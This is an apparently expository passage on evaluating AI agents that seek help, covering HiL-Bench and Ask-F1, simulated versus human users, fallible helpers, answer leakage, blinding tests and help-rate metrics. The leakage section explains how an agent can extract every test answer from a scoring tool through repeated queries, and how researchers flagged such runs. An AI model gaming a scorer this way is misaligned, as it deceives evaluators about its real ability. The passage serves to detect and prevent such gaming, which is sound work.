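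Each task had to pass two checks. Without the question tool, reference models could solve it at most 5% of the time, which confirms that the missing information matters. When given all the missing information, at least one model had to solve it reliably, which confirms that little else prevents success. The paper sets the threshold for the second check near 90%, while the HiL-Bench leaderboard lists 85%. Because the checks select tasks where success rates drop sharply without the information, the size of that drop doesn't estimate how often missing information causes failures in ordinary work.

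The helper is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Scale AI keeps frozen so that later results stay comparable. It compares each of the agent's questions with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the helper returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can unlock at most one answer, so an agent can't get every answer by asking what else it should know.

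Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. To test this on the database tasks, Scale AI gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task text and the question tool but no way to inspect the database, run queries or look up business rules. The share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%. The share fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the task text. The test covers only one model and one kind of task, but it suggests that an evaluation that allows questions only at the start would miss most of the skill that HiL-Bench measures.

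### Question precision, gap recall and Ask-F1

*Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap. *Gap recall* is the share of planted gaps that the agent resolves by asking. *Ask-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has 5 gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, 4 of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%.

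$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = 14.5\%$$

An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking the helper a huge number of questions. If the agent had resolved the same 4 gaps with 5 questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

An agent with a higher Ask-F1 can still finish fewer tasks. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%, but it will almost certainly fail because four gaps remain. An agent that resolves all five gaps with 50 questions can finish the task, yet its Ask-F1 is only 18%. Whether 50 questions are too many depends on what the helper's time is worth. The evaluator should therefore report precision, recall and the pass rate separately. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard, GLM-5.1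 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both pass about 20% of tasks, although their Ask-F1 scores are 30% and 43%.

### Results by model

The figures below come from the results table in the May 2026 revision of HiL-Bench, the latest one found. The revision's text differs from the table in places. For example, the text gives the best scores when agents can ask questions as 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks, while the table gives 39.3% and 9.4%. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

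| Tasks | Model | Full information | Questions allowed | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
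| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models' results show why the full-information run is useful. With full information, both models passed 86.0% of the database tasks and 67.3% of the software tasks. With questions allowed, GPT-5.4 passed 17.3% of the database tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 5.3%. This difference probably comes from how the two models asked questions and used the answers, since their equal scores with full information suggest that they write queries about equally well. On software tasks, every model scored below 10% with questions allowed, and the models differed by a few tasks out of 150.

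Claude Opus 4.6 lost 51 points on the database tasks even though it resolved 61% of the gaps. Much of this loss comes from the scoring, because one unresolved gap is usually enough to fail a task. If a learner resolves each gap with probability 0.61 and a task has four gaps, it has a 0.61⁴, or 14%, chance of resolving all four in one attempt. Over three attempts, its chance of doing this at least once is 36%, close to the model's actual score of 39.3%. This calculation assumes gaps and attempts are independent, which can't be true in general. For GPT-5.4, it gives a pass rate below 1%, far under the actual 17.3%, perhaps because that model's good questions were concentrated in a few tasks.

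Newer models have since replaced all four. The revision also covers GPT-5.5, which passed 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks with questions allowed. The software score is more than three times the best in the table. The revision gives no full-information scores for GPT-5.5, so its drop can't be calculated.

### The software around the model

These results all come from one harness, SWE-Agent, with a prompt stating that a knowledgeable human is available. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), tested HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. Both have built-in question tools but rarely used them, sometimes because the harness discouraged or prevented questions once implementation had begun.

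The researchers then added a separate question tool and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to an instruction that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't, which raised its average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per run. The same wording added less than one question per run for Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the codebase held the answer.

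The new instructions didn't change the model's weights, so greater coding skill can't explain the 46-point gain. Codex must have lost most of those points by not asking for help. The result also weakens HiL-Bench's conclusion that poor help-seeking is a "model-level flaw", because GPT-5.5's pass rate across all tasks varied with the setup. It was 29% in SWE-Agent, 7% in Codex with the old instructions, and 53% in Codex with the new ones.

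Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so an instruction to always ask questions suits this benchmark well. The same instruction might produce many needless questions on a complete task. An evaluator could check for this by adding some complete tasks.

Huang and colleagues also found that how often agents ask depends on the harness. The standard deviation of the request rate was 7.4 points across harnesses and 3.9 points across models. Most of the variation across harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A reported request rate should therefore be accompanied by the harness and its instructions as well as the model's name.

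Nobody answered the agents' questions in that study, so the researchers estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average full-information result for the same task, model and harness. When the goal was missing from the request, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, the rate rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about rules. The method takes little effort and needs no helper, but it assumes that one question obtains every missing fact and that an agent that learns those facts late performs as well as one that had them from the start.

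### When the helper also has to act

So far the helper has only supplied facts, but in technical support the customer also has to do things, such as turning off airplane mode. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated support calls in which the agent can change the customer's account but only the customer, played by another language model, can operate the phone. They ran 114 tasks in three ways. In the default run, the agent had to diagnose the fault and guide the customer. In the no-user run, the agent got a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. In the given-plan run, it got the correct sequence of steps but still had to guide the customer through them.

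The no-user run mostly tests reasoning, because there is nobody to talk to, and the given-plan run mostly tests communication. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of tasks in the default run and roughly 52% without the customer, a gain of 18 points. o4-mini gained 25 points, from 42% to roughly 67%. Having the plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The scores are dated because both models were superseded long ago, but the design still works for any task in which the helper has to act.

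GPT-4.1 failed about half the tasks even when it controlled everything, so communication was only part of the problem. The difference between the no-user and default runs shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. But default scores were close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, so a customer could hardly lower them further, and the smaller difference doesn't show that communication matters less in long tasks.

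Some of the drop came from the simulated customer, whose mistakes made success impossible in 3 of 50 conversations the researchers checked by hand. The full-information run can also distort the comparison. When Barres and colleagues gave agents more detailed workflow instructions, scores rose slightly in the default and no-user runs but fell in the given-plan run. They suspect that the extra text confused agents that already had the answer. If so, a full-information run that gives the learner too much text will underestimate its ability.

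### Does the drop show poor judgment?

HiL-Bench concludes that "judgment, not raw capability, is the binding constraint". The Codex result and a training experiment in the same paper support this. Scale AI trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ask-F1 and the pass rate both rose on 30 held-out database tasks and 30 held-out software tasks, and training on either kind of task also improved results on the other. The model received no reward for solving the task, so its higher pass rate presumably came from better questions. Full-information runs before and after training could test this, because those scores should stay about the same if only the questions improved.

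Other evidence suggests that asking more questions only partly makes up for missing context. In *InteractComp* (2025), which gives search agents ambiguous questions, GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions before answering. With the full context, it scored 68%. Agents in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) asked only 37% to 40% of the expected questions on tasks they failed, a much smaller share than on tasks they solved. This is a correlation, though, and harder tasks could cause both the missed questions and the failures.

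The full-information and help-on-request runs also differ in when and how the learner gets information. With full information, it gets a complete description at the start. When it has to ask, it gets separate answers partway through, perhaps after it has built something on a wrong assumption. Each exchange also makes its context longer, which may be why extra questions stopped helping the airline and retail agents in the previous section. Any of these differences could lower an agent's score even if it asked every right question at the right time.

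*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build a whole software project from a vague request and can put up to 16 questions to a simulated user. In an extra run on 50 projects, the researchers gave the agent every answer the user could have provided, along with the request, before it started. A language model had judged the request and answers together equivalent to the complete specification for all 50 projects. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete specification. For those models, part of the drop comes from having to assemble a specification out of separate answers, which is closer to ability than to judgment about when to ask. On the full set of 480 projects, GPT-5.5 obtained more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer tests (37.2% against 38.2%).

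The helper in HiL-Bench also accounts for a little of the 51-point drop. It recognized 91% of the questions that human labelers marked as good, so an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers in only about 69% of attempts. But the agent can rephrase a rejected question and has three attempts at each task, so the helper's errors can't explain a drop that large.

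Pass@3 may matter more, because it can make an unreliable learner look capable. Claude Opus 4.6 would score 90.7% with full information even if only one of its three attempts at each passed task succeeded, an average success rate of 30%. With questions allowed, such a learner would need to resolve every gap and do the rest of the work correctly in the same attempt, so part of its drop in score would come from unreliable work. Reporting the average success rate per attempt in both runs would show whether this is happening.

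The judgment explanation is convincing for GPT-5.3-Codex on database tasks, since a model that resolves 14% of the gaps will fail nearly every task however well it writes queries. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%, and we can't tell the effects of missed questions from those of late and scattered answers using the published runs.

Two more runs would separate them. In one, the evaluator attaches all the answers at the start as separate items, as Peng and colleagues did. In the other, the evaluator sends each answer unprompted when the learner reaches the gap, for example when it first opens the file or table where the problem appears. The learner then has to handle the interruption and the longer context, but doesn't have to notice the gap or ask about it. In the running example, the results might look like this.

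| Run | Score | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 88% | – |
| Separate answers at the start | 87% | 1 (assembling the answers) |
| Answers sent at each gap | 86% | 1 (interruption and late arrival) |
| Help on request | 84% | 2 (noticing gaps and asking) |

Here, only half of the 4-point drop would reflect poor judgment about asking. An evaluator who can't do the extra runs can compare the success rate of attempts in which the learner resolved every gap with the full-information success rate per attempt on the same tasks. If the learner still does worse after getting every answer, better judgment about when to ask won't close the whole difference.

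## Choosing the helper and checking what it gives away

In the running example, the helper adds 22 points because it is right on 95% of the 400 handed-over cases. A helper that was right on 60% of them would add 8 points, and one that was right on 30% would lower the team's score by 4 points. The learner is the same each time, so a claim that it "gains 22 points from help" is incomplete without a description of the helper.

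An evaluator should specify the helper as carefully as the test set. This includes what the helper knows (the task text, the state of the environment, perhaps the correct answer), what it may say, how often and in what way it errs, and whether it speaks only when asked. The evaluator should also record the exact version and prompt if the helper is a program, or the helpers' training, instructions and where they were recruited if they are people.

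The rules on what the helper may say can matter more than anything else on the list. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and a set of specialist models to run. In one task, the agents estimated from images how far the expansion of the universe had stretched the light of galaxies. When the instructions named the right specialist model and explained how to load it, 66% to 76% of finished runs still did little or no better than a trivial guess. With a full recipe for the task, every finished run reproduced the specialist's score. The agents got this information at the start, but a helper could give a learner the same recipe halfway through a test, which would then measure little more than the learner's ability to follow instructions.

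### Scripts, simulated users and people

A scripted oracle, such as the shortest-path advisor in the 2018 navigation study, costs almost nothing per answer and always gives the same answer to the same question, but it can answer only the questions its programmer foresaw. A language model can answer questions in any wording, but each answer requires a model call, answers vary between runs, and the developer may withdraw the model. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but could not, because it had gone out of service in October 2025. HiL-Bench avoids this problem by using a frozen open model.

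Human helpers are the most realistic and by far the most expensive. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service tasks. At that pace, one run through all 165 tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark they used, would take about 26 person-hours. People also remember tasks they have seen, so each further run needs new participants.

Direct comparisons of simulated and real users were still scarce, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), but two studies from 2026 provide them. Both use τ-bench, in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings for a customer. In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 tasks with 31 different simulated customers and with 451 people who played the customer from written instructions. The agent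 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer.

The simulated customers were more polite than people, pushed back less, and put more details into each message. The extra details are the most serious difference for an evaluator who wants to know whether a learner asks for what it needs. A learner that should have had to ask for an order number gets it in the first message, so its score rises even though it never asked.

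The simulators may not account for all of the 14-point gap. The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, and participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some participants may have strayed from their instructions and been happy with the result. A low success rate also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

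A simulator can also sound unlike a person and still give realistic scores. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style resembled people's, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. Yet across tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. When Zhou and colleagues prompted another simulator to behave more like a person, some features of its conversation moved closer to people's, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. An evaluator who needs a realistic team score should therefore check the agent's success rates with the simulator before checking the simulator's style.

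Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation across three runs was over 3 points for both, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the measured 8.9 points is as large as many published differences between agents.

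They then tested 18 tasks with people, three at each of six difficulty levels set by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task would still fail it five times in a row about 16% of the time, so choosing tasks the agent failed five times favors those where it did worse than its true rate by chance.

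Describing the helpers only as "real people" is also incomplete, because an agent's success rate can differ between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with human helpers who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with those who spoke African American Vernacular English.

An older paper, *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024), compared ideal advice with a person's advice for training an agent to cross a 12-by-12 grid without falling into holes. Before training, the agent received ratings of individual cells, either from a program that rated the whole grid or from a person who chose 10% of the cells to rate. The researchers set how uncertain the advice was, which determined how strongly it affected the agent. The scores below are the number of times the agent reached the goal in 10,000 attempts. Without advice, it scored 607.

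| Uncertainty | Program, all cells | Person, 10% of cells | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | −5.1% |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | +1.1% |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | −37% |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | −0.5% |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | +31% |

The person's advice helped about as much as the program's in three of the five settings, though it covered only a tenth of the cells. With half as many ratings, it was 19% to 77% worse than the program's. These figures come from one person advising on one map, which that person could see in full. Each figure is an average of 30 training runs, but repeating the training doesn't show how another person would have advised.

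For most evaluators, the practical choice is to use both simulators and people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The evaluator should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### When the helper is wrong

A test with a perfect helper can't show how a learner copes with the helper's mistakes. *Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019) studied this with an agent that follows written directions through photorealistic buildings and can ask which way to go next. A simulated user answered with the next move on the shortest path. The researchers then made the simulated user give a wrong answer with a fixed probability, usually a move close to the right direction.

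The study compared two rules for when the agent asks for help. Under the confidence rule, the agent asks when the probabilities it assigns to its two best moves differ by less than 0.5. Under the learned rule, asking is an extra action with a small penalty, and the agent learns when to take it through reinforcement learning. Without help, the agent succeeded 47.1% of the time.

| Wrong answers | Confidence rule: success | Questions per task | Learned rule: success | Questions per task |
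|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

The confidence rule is 7.5 points better with a perfect helper but 4.3 points worse when a fifth of the answers are wrong. A developer who tested only with a perfect helper would have picked the rule that does worse with a fallible user.

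The learned rule keeps its success rate by asking more than twice as many questions, which a real user might not tolerate. It also benefits because the simulated user made each error independently, so an agent sent the wrong way could ask again at the next junction and would probably get a right answer. A person with a mistaken idea of the building would repeat the mistake, and further questions would help less. An evaluator who adds errors to a scripted helper should therefore include some that persist throughout a task.

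Advice can also do harm when each answer is correct in a narrow sense. In *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, Avraham and Mirsky (2024) had a controller learn to work with a partner whose state it couldn't see. A step fails if the partner can't take the action the controller picks. In one scenario, the controller must accept a failed step early so that later steps can succeed. They tried two oracles. The "teacher" knows the whole system and recommends the best action for the long run, while the "expert" knows only the partner's side and recommends the action that looks best for the next step.

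Without an oracle, the controller failed in 47% to 49% of steps. It failed in 1% when it always consulted the teacher and in 99% when it always consulted the expert. Checking the expert's answers one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each was the best choice for the next step. The scenario is a small puzzle designed to cause this failure, so it shows that such harm is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

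Wiedmann and colleagues found something similar with recent language-model agents. On one of their tasks, a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, the available specialist scored 67.1% and the agents' own language model scored 96.7%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs anyway and averaged 68.5%. Detailed instructions for running the specialist lowered their accuracy from about 71% to 62%.

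### Leakage

A helper that can see the answer key can give away the solution when it is only supposed to supply a missing fact or check some work. The score then partly measures how well the learner gets answers out of the helper. The simplest way to prevent this is to withhold the answer key and give the helper only the facts it is allowed to state.

A helper that judges the learner's work needs a standard to judge it by. In another experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current submission against the test labels whenever they called it. They intended this as the strongest possible form of checking, and note that a real system would offer something weaker, such as a separate validation set.

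Even the total score alone can reveal every answer. On the astronomy questions, which have four options each, an agent could change one answer at a time and check whether the score changes. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more try shows which of the other two is right. This takes one call at the start and at most two per question, so an agent with no knowledge of astronomy could get all 152 questions right using 305 calls.

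To look for this kind of search, Wiedmann and colleagues flagged runs with at least five tool calls in which at least half of the repeated calls came after only file edits, with no code run since the previous call. The rule caught 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%). Most were on the galaxy task, where runs made up to 111 calls. Almost no runs met the rule on the astronomy questions, where the search would have been easiest.

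The scores below are for the three tasks where the specialist is better than the agents' own language model. A score of 0 means no better than the language model alone, and 1 means as good as the specialist.

| Model | No scoring tool | With the tool | With the tool, flagged runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that removing the flagged runs barely changes the results. This is true of the scores and of Qwen3.5-122B's gain from the tool, but Step-3.7-Flash's gain shrinks by nearly half, from 0.024 to 0.013. An evaluator measuring the helper's contribution should look at the change in the gain, since a small change in the score can be a large part of the gain.

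The rule probably also misses some runs. It would not catch an agent that repeatedly adjusted a setting, reran its code and checked the score, even though that agent would also be fitting its work to the test labels. Agents called the tool five or more times in 8% to 22% of runs, depending on the task and model. Capping the number of calls would limit both kinds of search. Letting the helper judge against validation data, and using the test labels only for the final score, would be safer still.

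### Clever Hans and the blinding test

Some help never appears in a log. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, ran trials in which Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and almost always wrong when the questioner didn't. Hans was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number.

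A person who supervises an AI agent can give it cues just as unintentionally. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are four-option questions, and the learner gets 70% right alone. A supervisor never gives an answer but asks "Are you sure?" whenever the learner is wrong, and the learner then switches to one of the other three options at random. It corrects a third of its 300 wrong answers this way, so its score rises to 80%, although the transcript shows no facts from the supervisor about any question. Supervisors can give similar cues by approving a plan, pausing before they reply, restarting a run that is going badly or choosing which of several outputs to submit.

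The evaluator can detect such help by changing what the helper knows and keeping everything else the same. In the informed run, the helper has the right answer to each question. In the blind run, it has no answers. In the swapped run, it has wrong answers that it believes are right, perhaps taken from a different task. A learner that works without hidden help should do equally well in all three runs. If a learner's outputs change to match the helper's wrong answers, its apparent knowledge was coming from the helper.

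Let $k$ be the share of questions on which the helper's knowledge decides the output, and $s$ the learner's accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{informed score} = k + (1-k)\,s, \qquad \text{swapped score} = (1-k)\,s,$$

and the difference between the two scores is exactly $k$. For example, suppose the helper decides a random 20% of the 1,000 answers, and the learner is right on 70% of the others, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options.

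| What the helper has | Right answers | Outputs that match the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 76% | 8% |
| No answer | 70% | 10% |
| A planted wrong answer | 56% | 28% |

The blind run lowers the score by only 6 points, because the learner would have got most of those questions right without help, while the swapped run lowers it by the full 20. The swapped run also separates hidden help from distraction. A confused helper might make the learner less accurate, but the extra errors would be spread over all three wrong options and wouldn't favor the planted one.

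The helper must keep the information it is allowed to give. In the hotel example from the previous section, the customer should know her £120-a-night limit in every run, and only her knowledge of which hotel counts as correct should change. With human helpers, neither the helper nor whoever scores the outputs should know which run is which. The evaluator should tell participants beforehand that some of their material may be wrong, and should use the swapped run only in a simulation or another setting where a wrong answer can't hurt anyone.

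### Checks before the main runs

A small pilot can reveal most of these problems. The evaluator can start by measuring the helper's accuracy on questions that have known answers and resemble those the learner is likely to ask. If the helper gets 95 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If the ask-rate is 40% and the helper takes over when asked, that interval alone spans nearly 4 points of team score. Accuracy on single answers would not have revealed the problem with the expert in the shared-control study, so the pilot should also include some whole tasks run under always-ask and never-ask.

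The evaluator can next check the content of the helper's answers by asking it for the final solution, whether a wrong submission is correct, and about something it isn't supposed to know. The helper should refuse or say that it doesn't know. The evaluator should then read a sample of pilot conversations, label each message as a fact, a next step, a verdict or a solution, and search the messages for text from the answer key. The evaluator can also count the facts that the helper volunteers, since these reduce the learner's need to ask.

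Finally, the evaluator should repeat some of the tasks with a second helper of different strength. With one-shot takeovers and a fixed ask-rate, the team score should change by the ask-rate times the difference in the helpers' accuracy on the handed-over cases. In the running example, replacing a helper that is right on 95% of those cases with one that is right on 75% would lower the team score by 8 points. If the score changed by some other amount, that would suggest that the learner asks the weaker helper more or less often, or about different cases.

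The second helper can also reverse a ranking. In the first section, Learner A (60% alone, asking on 80% of cases) beat Learner B (80% alone, asking on 10%) with an oracle that was right 95% of the time. With a helper that is right 75% of the time, B scores 79.5% and A scores 72%. The two learners tie when the helper is right about 86% of the time. If evaluators report that figure, readers can work out which learner would do better with their own helper.

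## Measuring how much help was used

An ask-rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose an agent asks one question during a task of 100 steps, and the answer determines the next 20 steps. Its ask-rate is 100% if measured by tasks with a question, 1% by steps with a question, and 20% by steps that the answer determined. All three figures are correct, so a developer could make the agent look more independent by reporting only the 1%.

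Published rates differ just as widely. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) tests a system that translates English instructions for robots into formal logic, one symbol at a time, and asks the user for help when it is unsure of the next symbol. In one setup, the system estimated its confidence by sampling a language model ten times for each symbol, and the user helped with 3.4% of symbols and 30% of instructions. With five samples per symbol, those rates rose to 4.7% and 58%.

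The share of tasks completed without help indicates how often the learner could have run unattended, and the number of questions per task indicates how often it interrupts someone. The number of assisted steps indicates how much of the work relied on an answer. Counting these steps requires judging how far each answer's influence reached, so the evaluator needs a written rule for this before the test.

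### What to log

A reader who has the raw counts can work out any of these rates. For each task, the evaluator should record five things.

| Record | What the evaluator would miss without it |
|---|---|
| Requests from the learner, answered or not | Questions that the helper ignored |
| Interruptions by the helper | Corrections that the learner never asked for |
| Steps taken by the helper | The difference between a short takeover and a long one |
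| Helper minutes, including time spent watching | The cost of supervision when nothing goes wrong |
| Content supplied | Whether a message gave one fact or the whole solution |

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a browser extension that records some of this automatically. A language-model agent and a person share a task on a website. The agent shows each step it plans to take and carries it out within five seconds unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent, take any number of steps and hand control back. The extension captures the person's clicks and typing, and a language model converts them into the same kinds of step that the agent takes, so the number of steps each took can be compared.

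The CowPilot agent cannot ask questions, so its ask-rate is always zero, and help can be measured only from the interruptions and the person's steps. The published measures also leave out time. An agent that takes 6.4 steps per task, with up to five seconds of notice for each, can take up about half a minute of a person's attention even if the person never intervenes.

The log should also cover helpers that aren't people. When the system in *ConformalNL2LTL* could consult a second language model before asking the user, the user's share of the symbols fell from 3.4% to zero, and the success rate stayed near 95%. This left the user with less work, but the main model had not improved. It was GPT-4o in both cases, and the second model was now giving the help that the user had given before.

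### A small share of the steps

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The step and interruption counts below are averages per task.

| Run | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
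| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 | – |

People took 15% of the steps when working with GPT-4o, and the success rate nearly doubled. They usually stepped in when the agent was stuck or had made an obvious mistake, which is when a single step can decide whether the task succeeds. In one case, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space". A person took it there, and the agent then found the right post and finished the task. The agent took most of the steps on that task, but it had been stuck until the person helped.

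The 15% therefore measures the person's workload, while the change in success rate measures what the help contributed. With help, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 47 points and Llama's by 77. The person working with Llama took fewer than half as many steps as a person working alone, but the pair's success rate was 8 points lower.

Huq and colleagues also report that the agent "drives up to half of task success on its own". They base this on the share of tasks in which the agent took the final step, which was 52% with GPT-4o. An agent can take the final step after a person has rescued the task, so the figure doesn't measure independent work.

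Both models are long out of date, and the study was small. Its users were three of its authors, who presumably knew the system well. If each of them did all 27 tasks in every run, the pair's 6-point lead over a person alone comes from about 5 attempts out of 81. The 47-point gain is far too large to come from so few attempts.

### Meeting a success target by asking more

Developers can also fix the success rate in advance and let the amount of help vary. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The language models used in the paper are now obsolete, but later planners still use the method.

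The language model first writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. The scores needn't be accurate probabilities, because the researchers calibrate a threshold on $N$ example scenarios for which they know the right action. Let $f_i$ be the score that the model gave to the right action in example $i$, and let $1-\epsilon$ be the success rate that the user wants. Then

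$$\kappa_i = 1 - f_i, \qquad \hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest } \kappa_i,$$

and the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest value. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. In practice, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they collected.

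This technique is called conformal prediction. If new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, the right action is among the options kept at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that the method limits the risk of failure without verifying any individual action. The guarantee covers the robot and the person together, and it assumes the person always picks the right option and the robot can carry it out.

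The guarantee holds however poor the language model is. If the model gives correct actions low scores, the threshold falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 on a set of kitchen tasks with an 85% success target. The plans were correct 87% of the time with each model, but the robot needed help on 67% of tasks with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, a difference the success rates alone don't show. Without help, PaLM-2L's plans were correct 62% of the time.

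In an extreme case from *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), a small language model, Gemma3-1B, steered an agent through a grid world with six possible actions. Before any training on the task, the model met a 95% target with a success rate of 100% by keeping all six actions as options at every step, so a person made every decision. Most of the later reduction in help came from making the model better at the task. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of steps with help from 100% to 12.7%, and adding a penalty for keeping wrong options alongside the right one cut it to 9.7%.

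They also ran the model trained with the penalty at other targets.

| Target | Success with help | Steps with help | Missions with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 85% to 96% increased the success rate by 2 points and reduced the share of missions with no help by 54 points. Someone who could accept a 97% success rate would have little reason to choose the higher target.

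A high help rate can also come from the tasks. A robot told to fetch "the bowl" when there are two has to ask which one, however good its model is. We can therefore use help rates to rank planners only if the planners face the same tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of a planner's uncertainty.

### Low ask-rates and silent errors

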